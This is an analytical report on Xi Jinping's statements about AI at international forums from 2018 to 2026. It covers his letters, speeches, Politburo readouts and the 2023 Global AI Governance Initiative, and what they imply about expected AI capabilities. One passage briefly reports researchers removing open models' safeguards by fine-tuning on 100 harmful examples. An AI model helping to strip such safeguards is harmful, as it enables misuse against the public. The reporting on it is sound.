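# What Xi Jinping has said about AI at international forums, and what it implies about the capabilities he expects

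## How Xi's statements on AI are produced and what they can show

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. His power comes from his post as general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, which controls the state. He is also president, the title he uses when meeting foreign governments, and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Since 2018 he has spoken or written about artificial intelligence (AI) to international audiences at technology fairs in Chinese cities, the Belt and Road Forum (a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme), and summits of BRICS, the G20 and APEC (the forum of Asia-Pacific economies). In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech entirely about AI.

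Analysts study these texts closely because Xi rarely gives interviews and the Party leadership debates in secret. The China Media Project describes the Party's official language as one of the best clues to what happens inside the Party. Xi's words also carry more weight than those of earlier leaders. *What Xi Jinping's Speeches Tell about His Policy Agenda* (Lim, 2025) found that top-level attention narrowed between his first and second terms and that policy followed his personal agenda more closely. His expectations of AI therefore matter for how China funds and regulates the technology, and for what it might agree to abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

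Almost all of these statements combine a capability expectation with diplomatic positioning. A capability expectation is a belief about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Diplomatic positioning is wording that wins partners, status or influence over rules, whatever the speaker believes about the technology. An offer to train engineers from poorer countries makes as much sense if Xi wants those countries' votes at the United Nations as it does if he thinks AI will spread as electricity did. How well a reader can separate the two depends a good deal on the kind of text.

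### Letters, speeches and readouts

The least substantial of Xi's statements on AI are the congratulatory letters he sends to conferences, which someone else usually reads out. Dahe (2018) reported that Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai and later China's premier, read out Xi's letter at the first World AI Conference in September 2018. Only Xi signs the letters, so the drafters are unknown, though they are presumably his staff. The letter is meant for the delegates, but also for the local officials and companies that take Xi's interest as encouragement. The bilingual version in China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) has only four sentences of substance, and even those are a news report's paraphrase. A letter shows which general judgement about AI Xi was willing to endorse in a given year, but little more about his own view.

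A speech published in full gives a reader far more, including the comparisons, the order of the points and the exact verbs, but many people still help write it. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the RAND research institute, describes the process, drawing on the account of Wu Guoguang, who once took part in it. Leaders pick a drafting team and give it directives. The team researches and writes the text, leaders and other interested parties comment on it, and a senior body, typically the Politburo (the Party's two dozen or so top leaders), approves the result. The Party uses this process for both its decisions and its leaders' speeches. According to the South China Morning Post, the process took ten months for Xi's 68-page address to the 2017 Party congress. Xi headed the drafting team, and five officials did much of the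 daily work.

A ten-minute summit statement will not get the ten months of drafting that a congress address does, but professional writers still work on it. Mai, in *The Communist Party ghostwriters who wrote the book on Xi Jinping*, describes He Yiting, who spent 24 years at the Party's Central Policy Research Office and served as a chief speech-writer. Zhao, in *Ghostwriters of Reform*, himself a veteran of official drafting, calls the job dancing in shackles. A striking phrase about AI may therefore have started with an adviser, but Xi approves what he delivers, and the Party then treats it as his. Mai reported elsewhere that Li Zhanshu, when he was Xi's chief of staff, described Xi's political theory as a series of Xi's public remarks.

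The larger distortion in the speeches comes from their audience. When the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, prints a speech that Xi gave to foreigners, it puts his state title next to his name, and for a speech to a Chinese audience it prints the name alone. China Media Project (2025) counted 65 speeches of the foreign-facing sort over four years and found some variation on "sharedness" in all but two. Talk of shared benefits from AI thus tells a reader next to nothing about AI, since Xi brings the same vocabulary to nearly every subject he raises with foreigners. The speech of July 2026 had two audiences at once. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that he was addressing both the nation and the world. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and discusses Chinese technology policy.)

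A readout is an official summary published in place of a full text that the public never sees. The important readouts on AI come from Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the leadership. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes the usual session as 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 of closing remarks by the chairman. The Central Policy Research Office chooses the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, preparation can take months and as many as three dress rehearsals, and the lecturer's role is more to fit Xi's priorities than to challenge them. Xinhua, the state news agency, then reports in the third person what Xi "stressed" and "pointed out".

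Xi speaks at Politburo study sessions as general secretary, according to the heading of the April 2025 readout, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). His readers are officials who have to act on his words. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who lists sending signals to lower officials among the purposes of the sessions, along with building consensus and polishing leaders' images. For example, ChinaTalk points to industry-ministry guidance on blockchain from 2021 that quoted a 2019 study session. Readouts are not statements to an international forum, but they are a useful check on Xi's statements abroad. If he describes AI the same way to his own officials as to foreign presidents, courtesy to foreigners cannot fully explain what he says.

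The weakness of shorter reports is that an editor chooses what to include. The July 2026 speech shows some of the effect, because Xinhua issued the full text and shorter reports on the same day. In the full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asks how people should get along with thinking machines and separates AI's "inherent" risks from its "secondary" ones. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) omits both points. Another Xinhua report, published by People's Daily as *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), includes the question about thinking machines, which is the line that bears most directly on what Xi thinks AI is.

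Helen Toner of Georgetown University observed, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, that the April 2025 readout mentions neither large language models nor any of the future systems that Silicon Valley talks about. Readouts can leave out things Xi said, so the omission is good evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to read, but weaker evidence of what Xi said in the room, and weaker still of what he believes. A Politburo readout is longer and more carefully prepared than an English wire story, so it probably leaves out less than the July example did, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

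### Set phrases

Much of what looks like plain description in these texts consists of approved set phrases, which Chinese officials call *tifa* (提法). China Media Project (2012) stresses that the Party always uses such phrases deliberately. Wang explains that leaders argue over a wording in internal channels, settle on one, and publish it. Officials lower down then show loyalty by repeating it word for word, and a rephrasing would imply a different judgement. In 2013, for example, the leadership announced a change of economic policy by calling the role of markets in allocating resources "decisive" instead of "fundamental".

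When Xi repeats a phrase about AI, it shows that the official position stands, but it is weak evidence of what he was thinking that day. In July 2026 he spoke of human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and joint creation and sharing. The October 2018 readout has the same run of phrases, applied to the "intelligent" economy, so they don't show a new vision of life alongside intelligent machines. New wording deserves more attention, especially when it replaces an old formula or appears in several places within a short time. Counting words inside one document is a poor substitute for tracing how a phrase arose, who took it up, and where it appears in major documents. Wang gives the example of analysts who made much of "security" appearing 91 times in the 2022 Party congress report, compared with 54 times in the previous one.

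Two Chinese terms cause most of the trouble in translation. 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safe" and "secure", so an English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of runaway systems when the author meant hackers or political stability. The Chinese text of the July 2026 speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), contains an old formula, 安全、可靠、可控, which DigiChina translated in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable". The official 2026 English version has "safe, secure and controllable", which translates 安全 with both words and omits "reliable". 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", also has several meanings. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among them, and in the compound 自主可控 it refers to supply chains free of foreign interference. Only the context can show which kind of control Xi means, as when he adds that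 AI must always remain under human control.

### What a leader would expect, and how he might talk

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads through the whole economy and changes it over decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, describes an ongoing debate over whether Beijing is serious about AGI or mainly wants applied AI throughout the economy.

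A leader who saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity would talk about factories, hospitals and skills. He would think in five-year plans, worry about lost jobs, misuse and countries left behind, and offer training courses and shared software. If he expected AGI soon, he would have reason to speak of machines doing people's work rather than helping with it. He might mention a deadline or a race, and he would want chips and talent concentrated in the few laboratories that could build it. If he expected superintelligence, he would probably make the danger of losing control the main subject of a speech instead of mentioning it in passing, and his serious proposals would include binding limits on China's own developers.

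It is hard to infer from Xi's speeches how capable he expects AI to become. Someone can believe that AGI is coming and also that it will spread through the economy much as electricity did, so comparing AI to the steam engine does not rule out large expectations. A leader who privately expected superintelligence would also have good reasons to leave it out of a G20 speech, since mentioning it might spur on rivals, frighten his own public, and spoil an offer of friendly technology to developing countries. Warnings about AI can serve other purposes too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's July 2026 forum, suggested that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing gains a claim to global leadership by taking up other countries' safety concerns. The strongest evidence therefore comes from statements Xi had reason not to make, because they depart from a settled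 formula, commit China to spend money or accept limits, or tell an audience what it does not want to hear.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed while Xi has been in power. Around 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through particular uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. High praise for AI in that year therefore referred to a narrower technology than the same words do in 2026.

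### Five questions for each statement

Texts this different in length and purpose need a common test, and five questions supply one.

1. **What does Xi compare AI with?** Steam and electricity suggest a general-purpose technology. Nuclear weapons, or a claim that nothing in history compares, would suggest something else.
2. **What does he say AI does by itself?** "Doctors use AI" and "machines think" describe different things, and the grammar often shows it: either people are the subject of the verb or the system is.
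3. **What time span does he name?** A date is rare and valuable. "A historic opportunity" is not a date.
4. **Which risks does he name?** Unemployment, fraud and a widening gap between countries could follow from almost any powerful technology. Loss of control, in the sense of systems that people can no longer direct or stop, presupposes systems able to act on their own.
5. **What does China commit itself to?** Training places and new organisations are compatible with every expectation. A limit on Chinese developers would be harder to explain as diplomacy.

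What Xi's statements can show about the capabilities he expects depends on how much space they give AI. If he gives it two sentences in a speech on world trade, the absence of a timeline means very little. The latest texts, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026) and *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), delivered to APEC's leaders a day later, both deal with the regional economy as a whole. A four-sentence letter about AI alone is also too short for an omission to be read as deliberate. China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Smart China Expo* (2018) reports the earliest text, which mentions AI in the same sentence as the internet and big data.

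| Date | Forum | Form of text | Share about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Aug 2018 | Smart China Expo, Chongqing | Letter | One of three technologies named |
| 17 Sep 2018 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Letter | All |
| 31 Oct 2018 | Politburo study session | Readout | All |
| 2018–2024 | G20 summits | Speeches in full | A sentence to a short passage |
| 16 May 2019 | Conference on AI and education, Beijing | Letter | All |
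| 23 Aug 2023 | BRICS summit, Johannesburg | Speech in full | A short passage |
| 18 Oct 2023 | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing | Speech in full, with the separate Global AI Governance Initiative | A short passage; all of the Initiative |
| 20 Jun 2024 | World Intelligence Expo, Tianjin | Letter | Nearly all |
| 25 Apr 2025 | Politburo study session | Readout | All |
| 5 Sep 2025 | World Smart Industry Expo, Chongqing | Letter | Nearly all |
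| 1 Nov 2025 | APEC leaders' meeting, Gyeongju | Speech in full | A short passage |
| Jan 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | Readout | Part |
| 17 Jul 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Speech in full | All |
| 18 Nov 2026 | APEC CEO Summit, Shenzhen | Speech in full | Part |
| 19 Nov 2026 | APEC leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Speech in full | Part |

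## The letters to the World AI Conference and other technology events, 2018–2025

The letter that Li Qiang read out in Shanghai on 17 September 2018 is the earliest text in which Xi addressed an international audience only about AI. News reports quote or paraphrase different parts of it. China Daily gave four sentences, and Wang (2018), in *构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类*, a commentary in a Shanghai newspaper, quoted another. The fullest English summary, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), includes all of these and appears to keep the original order. Together the reports give about six sentences besides the greetings.

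### The 2018 letter, sentence by sentence

Xi begins by saying that a new generation of AI is "booming" (蓬勃兴起, literally "rising vigorously") around the world, has given economic and social development new momentum, and is "profoundly changing" (正在深刻改变) how people work and live. 正在 marks an action already under way, so Xi is describing the present rather than making a prediction.

Next he calls AI a development opportunity. He says countries need to cooperate to seize it and to deal with the new issues AI raises in law, security, employment, ethics and government. The Chinese for "issues" is 课题, an ordinary word for a research topic, milder than "risk" or "challenge". Most of these issues could arise with any widely used technology. The employment issue depends more on what AI can do, since AI threatens jobs only if it can take over some of the work. "Security" again translates the ambiguous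 安全, and the context doesn't settle its meaning.

In the third sentence, Xi says China is willing to join other countries in promoting development, safeguarding security and sharing results. He uses the familiar language of sharing, in three parallel phrases that each begin with 共, "together".

Only the fourth sentence is about the future. Xi writes that China is pursuing "high-quality development", the Party's term for growth that relies more on innovation than on the volume of investment, and that developing and applying AI will (将) raise the "level of intelligence" of the economy and society and strengthen public services and city management. China Daily's version leaves this sentence out, and Xinhua's *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018) omits it too. A foreigner who relied on the English wire report would have read about cooperation but not about what Xi expected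 AI to do.

This was a modest expectation. Beside Wang's commentary, the newspaper reported a conference talk by Wu Zhiqiang, a planner and vice-president of Tongji University, that gives an idea of what AI for city management meant at the time. Before the 2010 Shanghai Expo, his team had divided the site into 22,525 cells and simulated crowds of up to a million people. The model showed that visitors on the riverbank could become trapped, and the organisers moved the China pavilion from the river to the square at the main entrance.

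Xi ends the letter by offering exchanges in technology, data sharing and application markets, and a share in the opportunities of the digital economy. He also hopes the delegates will help AI benefit humankind.

Later that autumn Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted the forecast in a lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He said that AI could already beat people at single, well-defined tasks such as the board game Go, but that general AI was "still in its starting phase" and existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He called human-level machine intelligence the field's ultimate goal, and said that unrealistic targets had caused several of its past slumps. Evidently a senior scientist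 could praise Xi's letter and play down general AI in the same lecture without seeing a contradiction. The lecture shows how the Chinese establishment understood the letter, though Xi himself may have thought differently.

Shanghai's leaders treated the letter as an instruction. According to Wenhui Daily (2018), Li Qiang toured the exhibition the day after the opening and said that Xi had pointed out the direction for AI. He called for faster breakthroughs in core technology and for Shanghai to attract leading companies and top talent. He also told a group of investors that the city would carry out the spirit of the letter, and invited them to invest more. By contrast, *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), a summary by the American industry body USITO, covers only the letter's sentence on law, security, employment, ethics and governance.

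### One letter to Shanghai, and many to other cities

Xi seems to have written to the World AI Conference only once. When the foreign ministry announced that he would open the 2026 conference in person, Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping to attend World AI Conference for first time*, mentioned only a letter to the inaugural event, and noted that Li Qiang, by then premier, had attended in 2024 and 2025. Shanghai's reports on the conference fit this. The city's economic commission began its 2018 report with Xi's letter. *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2020) begins instead with a speech in which Li urged the city to carry out the spirit of Xi's "important instructions", and the 2021 report opens in the same way. Local officials make so much of a letter from Xi that an unreported one is very unlikely.

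Xi wrote to several events with similar names, including Tianjin's World Intelligence Congress, Chongqing's Smart China Expo, and the fair the two cities jointly hosted in 2024 and 2025, under the English names World Intelligence Expo and World Smart Industry Expo. He also wrote to a conference on AI and education in Beijing and a Big Data Expo in Guiyang. A photograph in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Chinese vice premier stresses promoting healthy development of intelligent industry* (2019) shows Vice Premier Liu He reading out the 2019 letter to Chongqing.

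What Xi praises AI for in a letter depends a good deal on the host. In writing to Shanghai, a city of more than 20 million people, he praised its use in city management. His two letters of 16 May 2019 were also tailored to their hosts. He told the Beijing conference that education had a mission to train highly skilled people for AI (Xinhua, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to int'l conference on AI, education*, 2019), and he told the Tianjin congress that AI would drive industrial upgrading and productivity (Xinhua, *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress*, 2019). Neither passage is a considered list of what he thought AI could do.

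### Which phrases recur

Xi also made the Shanghai letter's strongest claim about technology in general. On the same day, 17 September 2018, he wrote to a conference on public science literacy in Beijing that the new technological revolution as a whole is "profoundly changing" humanity's ways of production and life, according to Xinhua's *国家主席习近平向世界公众科学素质促进大会致贺信* (2018). He used the phrase about momentum outside AI too. Two months later, in Chinese Academy of Engineering's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to 5th World Internet Conference* (2018), he wanted the digital economy and better internet governance to "inject new impetus" into the world economy.

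Xi used nearly the same sentence for three events in 2019. He told the Tianjin congress that AI was having significant and far-reaching effects on economic development, social progress and global governance. Ten days later, in Xinhua's *习近平向2019中国国际大数据产业博览会致贺信* (2019), he said the internet, big data and AI together were having such effects on economic development, social progress and people's lives. In August, in Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to 2019 Smart China Expo* (2019), he attributed almost exactly the same effects as in Tianjin to the technological revolution and the growth of the "intelligent industry".

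| Wording | Letters that contain it | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| "Profoundly changing" how people live, or work and live | World AI Conference 2018; AI and education 2019; World Smart Industry Expo 2025 | AI (in the science literacy letter of 2018, the whole technological revolution) |
| The internet, big data and AI named together | Smart China Expo 2018, 2019 and 2023; Big Data Expo 2019; World Intelligence Expo 2024 | Digital technology in general |
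| "Far-reaching" effects on economic development, social progress and one further item | World Intelligence Congress, Big Data Expo and Smart China Expo, all 2019 | AI; information technology; the technological revolution and smart industry |
| Driving force of a new technological revolution | AI and education 2019; World Intelligence Expo 2024 | AI |
| New problems in law, security and government | World AI Conference 2018, with employment and ethics; Big Data Expo 2019 | AI; big data |
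| Cooperation in, or attention to, AI "development and governance" | World Intelligence Expo 2024; World Smart Industry Expo 2025 | AI |
| Effect on "the progress of human civilization" | World Intelligence Expo 2024 only | AI |
| "Reshaping the global industrial landscape" | World Smart Industry Expo 2025 only | AI |
| "International public good" | World Smart Industry Expo 2025 only | AI |
| Coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards | World Smart Industry Expo 2025 only | AI |

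### The five questions

Xi does not compare AI with an earlier invention in any of these letters. The closest he comes is the phrase "new round" of technological revolution and industrial transformation, which places AI in a series with earlier industrial revolutions and so hints at a general-purpose technology. He often writes that AI changes, drives or reshapes something, but it is always something large and social, such as industry or ways of life. He never describes a system that reasons, decides or acts for itself. He also gives no dates, and the forecasts of 2018 and 2024 both use 将 ("will") without specifying a period.

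The letters become vaguer about risks over time. The 2018 letter to Shanghai is the only one that lists problems raised by AI. The 2019 letter to Guiyang applies the same sentence to big data, but replaces "issues" with the stronger "challenges" and drops employment and ethics, which suggests that the drafters saw those two as problems specific to AI. In the 2024 and 2025 letters, Xi speaks only of governance and "sound" development. Models had become far more capable by then, so the omission can hardly reflect a belief that AI had become less risky. Discussion of risks had more likely moved to other texts, since China had issued a statement of principles on AI governance in October 2023. Xi does not mention loss of control in any of the letters.

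Xi's commitments in these letters are weak throughout. He offered exchanges to delegates in Shanghai in 2018 and coordination to those in Chongqing in 2025. Both offers require little of China, and neither would limit a Chinese developer.

### Can a formula show anything?

There is a good case for ignoring these letters when asking what capabilities Xi expects. If the same sentence can describe AI, information technology or a whole technological revolution, it reveals little about AI in particular. The letters also give no sign of how much AI changed between 2019 and 2024. Xi called AI an important driving force of the new technological revolution in May 2019, when language models struggled to keep a page of text coherent, and he used nearly the same words in June 2024, when hundreds of millions of people had tried chatbots. In September 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Xinhua's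 *习近平向2023中国国际智能产业博览会致贺信* (2023) lists AI fourth of five technologies, between cloud computing and blockchain.

Chinese officials treat changes of wording as deliberate, so changes within the formula are worth examining. The fairest comparison is between letters to the same host, because so much of the content depends on the host. Xi's 2018 and 2019 letters to Chongqing listed AI third, after the internet and big data, and his 2023 letter listed it as one of five technologies. The 2025 letter opens with AI and doesn't mention the internet, big data or the others. His 2019 and 2024 letters to Tianjin are both mainly about AI, but its effects grow from "global governance" in 2019 to "the progress of human civilization" in 2024. The Chinese wording, given in *习近平向2024世界智能产业博览会致贺信* (2024) on the Tianjin news site 北方网, puts this larger effect in the future.

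Both changes also have more ordinary explanations. One of the Chongqing fair's themes in 2025 was "AI+", the name of the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy, so a letter about AI was to be expected. After Xi launched his Global Civilization Initiative in 2023, he used the word "civilization" when discussing many subjects. The Chongqing letters are still reasonable evidence that AI had become a higher priority for the leadership by 2025, because the organisers choose their themes to match policy. They are much weaker evidence of a new view of what AI will be able to do.

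The most striking new phrase is "international public good", which concerns who should benefit from AI. In economics, a public good is something, like a lighthouse, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025) reports Xi saying that AI "should be" such a good, which is a wish about how countries share it. His offer to share AI does not rule out that he expects it to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025) reports that in April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must make breakthroughs in basic theory and methods to seize the initiative in AI and win an advantage. He also told the Politburo that AI was profoundly changing how humanity produces and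 lives. He uses the same phrase with foreign guests, so it is probably more than a courtesy.

The letters clearly show a change in China's diplomacy. In 2018 Xi offered foreigners technology exchange, data sharing and market access, which are usual topics for a trade fair. In 2025 he offered to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which are matters for governments. Eight weeks later, in his speech to APEC's leaders, *共同开创可持续的美好明天* (Xi, 2025), he used the same three items to describe the work of the international AI organisation that China was proposing.

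## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that China issued in October 2023, partly repeats what Xi had told the BRICS summit in Johannesburg two months earlier. BRICS then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2023), delivered on 23 August, contains four sentences on AI. Xi called AI a new area of development and said the five countries had agreed to launch an AI Study Group soon, within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He also wanted them to "jointly fend off risks" and to agree on frameworks and standards that would make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

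Xi put these sentences under political and security cooperation, shortly after a passage on the war in Ukraine. The economic part of the speech covers the digital economy and a science park but not AI, whereas his letters to technology fairs had treated AI mainly as a source of growth. The placement may partly reflect the origin of the wording, since two of China's earlier papers on AI and security had already called for governance frameworks based on "broad consensus". In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun (2023), named one of them, the February 2023 concept paper for Xi's Global Security Initiative.

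Three of the four adjectives repeat the formula in the October 2018 Politburo readout, which DigiChina translated. The new one, "equitable", seems in English to refer to sharing AI fairly among countries. The Chinese word, 公平性, is less clear because the Initiative's official Chinese text also uses it for algorithms that do not discriminate by ethnicity, belief or sex. Xi may have meant either sense, or been content with both.

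Xinhua's *Xi urges BRICS to expand political, security cooperation for peace, tranquility* (2023) reports that Xi also said in the speech that AI could bring "huge development dividends" as well as risks, and that he proposed an international mechanism open to all. Neither remark appears in the English full text or in the Chinese one that Xinhua issued. The reporter may have worked from an earlier draft, or someone may have trimmed the official version. The omitted remarks contain little about what AI would be able to do.

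### What Xi said in Beijing, and who wrote the rest

On 18 October 2023 Xi opened the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. In his speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), he announced eight steps that China would take. The fifth, on science and technology, included AI. He said only that China would put forward an AI governance initiative at the forum and that it was offering exchanges and dialogue so that AI would develop in a "sound, orderly and secure" way. His other promises in that step were more definite, such as raising the number of joint laboratories to 100 within five years. Elsewhere in the speech he promised that two state banks would each open a financing window of 350 billion yuan.

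The choice of forum served a diplomatic purpose. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (Kong, 2025), a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes China as using its own platforms, including the Belt and Road, to build a consensus on AI governance. By Xi's count, more than 150 countries had signed Belt and Road documents by October 2023.

The Initiative is a separate document from Xi's speech, written on China's behalf by an unnamed "we". On the day of the speech, the Foreign Ministry said Xi had announced that China "will launch" it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the text. The Foreign Ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is dated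 20 October. No official has said who drafted the Initiative. The ministry keeps it with its other position papers on a page of its arms control department.

The statement that AI must remain under human control comes from the document the government published, not from Xi's remarks to the Belt and Road Forum. Xi endorsed the document by announcing it at his own forum, and he would hardly have done so without approving the text. The statement is therefore good evidence of the position he was willing to back in public, but much weaker evidence of how he would describe AI in his own words.

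The Initiative repeats Xi's Johannesburg sentence on risks and frameworks, including its four adjectives, almost word for word. The Chinese text introduces it with 我们重申 ("we reaffirm"), while the English has "We call on all countries", which hides the repetition. The opening line also reuses Xi's description of AI as a new area of development.

### What the provisions assume about AI

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven points on topics from climate change to ethics review. The table sorts the points that concern AI's abilities or China's interests.

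| Provision | What it assumes AI may be able to do | Diplomatic interest |
|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable risks" | Things that nobody can foresee; no ability named | Slight |
| Testing and management by risk level | Some systems will be more dangerous than others | Presents China as a responsible regulator |
| AI that "always remains under human control" | Possibly act outside human direction; possibly no more than need an off switch | Slight |
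| Misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime | Help such groups; no weapon named | Security cooperation with other governments |
| No manipulation of opinion or interference abroad | Influence the public of another country | Protects the Party's control of information |
| Military caution, "especially" by major countries | Matter in war | Asks rivals for restraint without setting a limit |
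| Equal rights to AI; open-source sharing | Be useful to every country | Wins over developing countries; widens China's own access |
| No exclusive blocs or supply-chain barriers | Nothing specific | Opposes US controls on technology |
| Discussion of a UN institution | Need international rules | Moves rule-making to a body where developing countries are the majority |

The Initiative's reference to "unpredictable risks" closely follows official wording that predates the chatbots that alarmed governments in 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has almost the same sentence, with "unforeseeable security challenges". The Chinese phrase used in 2023, 难以预知, means "hard to foresee", which is a little milder than the English. The Initiative acknowledges uncertainty about AI but offers no forecast. It is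 bolder about AI's effects, stating that AI already has a profound influence on "the progress of human civilization". Xi used that phrase in his 2024 letter to Tianjin, so the larger claim in that letter was by then an official formula rather than a new judgement.

The most practical item is the demand for testing by risk level. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for "tiered and category-based management", with stricter rules for riskier systems. This presupposes that some AI is dangerous enough to need testing, but the Initiative does not say what the tests should look for. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology and a test for politically forbidden answers would both meet the demand.

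### "Human control"

The Initiative is the first text in the record of Xi's international statements on AI to contain the words "human control". Earlier texts used only "controllable", a broader and ambiguous term. The Initiative calls on "R&D entities", the companies and institutes that build AI, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also asks them to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

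A committee advising the Chinese government had already published this sentence, with the identical Chinese wording 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, in its ethical norms of September 2021. The wording therefore predates the new fears about runaway AI in the autumn of 2023, though a reader at the time could easily have taken it for a response to them. The norms apply to Chinese developers, suppliers and users. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives the sentence in English. It follows a list of people's rights to refuse a service that uses AI, to stop interacting with it at any time, and to shut the system down at any time. Control of this sort matters for a recommendation engine as much as for a machine more intelligent than its makers.

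The phrase then moved into Chinese diplomacy. The Foreign Ministry's 2021 military paper said that weapon systems must be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asked governments to make developers keep AI "always under the control of humans". The Initiative shortened this and addressed developers directly. Because the principle predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the 2023 sentence is weak evidence that the leadership changed its mind about AI's abilities after that release. The leadership may have come to care more about an old principle, which would explain why it appeared in a document that Xi announced himself. Fudan University quotes Xi as later saying that AI must remain "under human control at all times". He did not mention the related fear, "loss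 of control", in his international speeches until July 2026.

The initiative that the government issued under Xi's name describes AI's abilities less vividly than Ambassador Zhang Jun had three months earlier. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and that it must not become "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and to make sure that machines did not kill on their own. The most likely reason for the difference is that a text meant to attract many governments has to be calmer than a speech, though the leadership may have thought Zhang was exaggerating.

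The same committee's domestic governance principles of June 2019 end with a call for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI in the future" (未来更高级人工智能), to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Initiative uses nearly the same words about direction but leaves out the reference to more advanced AI. It calls on governments only to follow technological developments closely and to assess risks. It also does not mention AGI, though Chinese specialists did discuss it. An undated consultation draft on global AI governance by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba describes large language models as marking a leap from "weak" AI towards AGI. The Initiative's omission of AGI does not show that China's leaders disbelieved in it, but the Initiative is not evidence that they expected it either.

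### Misuse, war and open sharing

The Initiative's provisions on misuse concern what people do with AI. They list terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal gangs, but no particular attack. On military use, the Initiative keeps one clause of the 2021 paper, which asks countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible". It drops the paper's stricter parts, including the appeal not to seek absolute military advantage. The remaining text would not oblige the Chinese army to change anything.

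The initiative's support for open-source sharing is the provision hardest to reconcile with a belief in very dangerous AI, because anyone, including terrorists, can download an open-source model. That same autumn, *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, described an experiment by Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The researchers removed the safeguards from several open models by training them further on 100 harmful examples, which took one hour on one graphics processor. Leaders who expected the next models to help build weapons would have had reason to hesitate before recommending open-source sharing.

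The Initiative's call for sharing is weaker evidence of the capabilities Xi expects than it looks, because Chinese companies were behind on the most advanced systems in 2023 and had more to gain from other people's open models than to lose from publishing their own. The Chinese text also uses the softer "encourage" (鼓励) where the English has "We call for".

The Chinese text is harsher on other points. The English opposes obstructing other countries' AI development and disrupting the global supply chain, while the Chinese adds 恶意, "maliciously", to both. The English condemns using "AI technologies" to manipulate opinion abroad, but the Chinese condemns using an *advantage* in them (技术优势), which points to whichever country is ahead. These phrases concern the conduct of states, particularly the United States. They indicate that Beijing thought AI was worth quarrelling over, but not how far it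 expected AI to develop.

### The chip controls and the Bletchley summit

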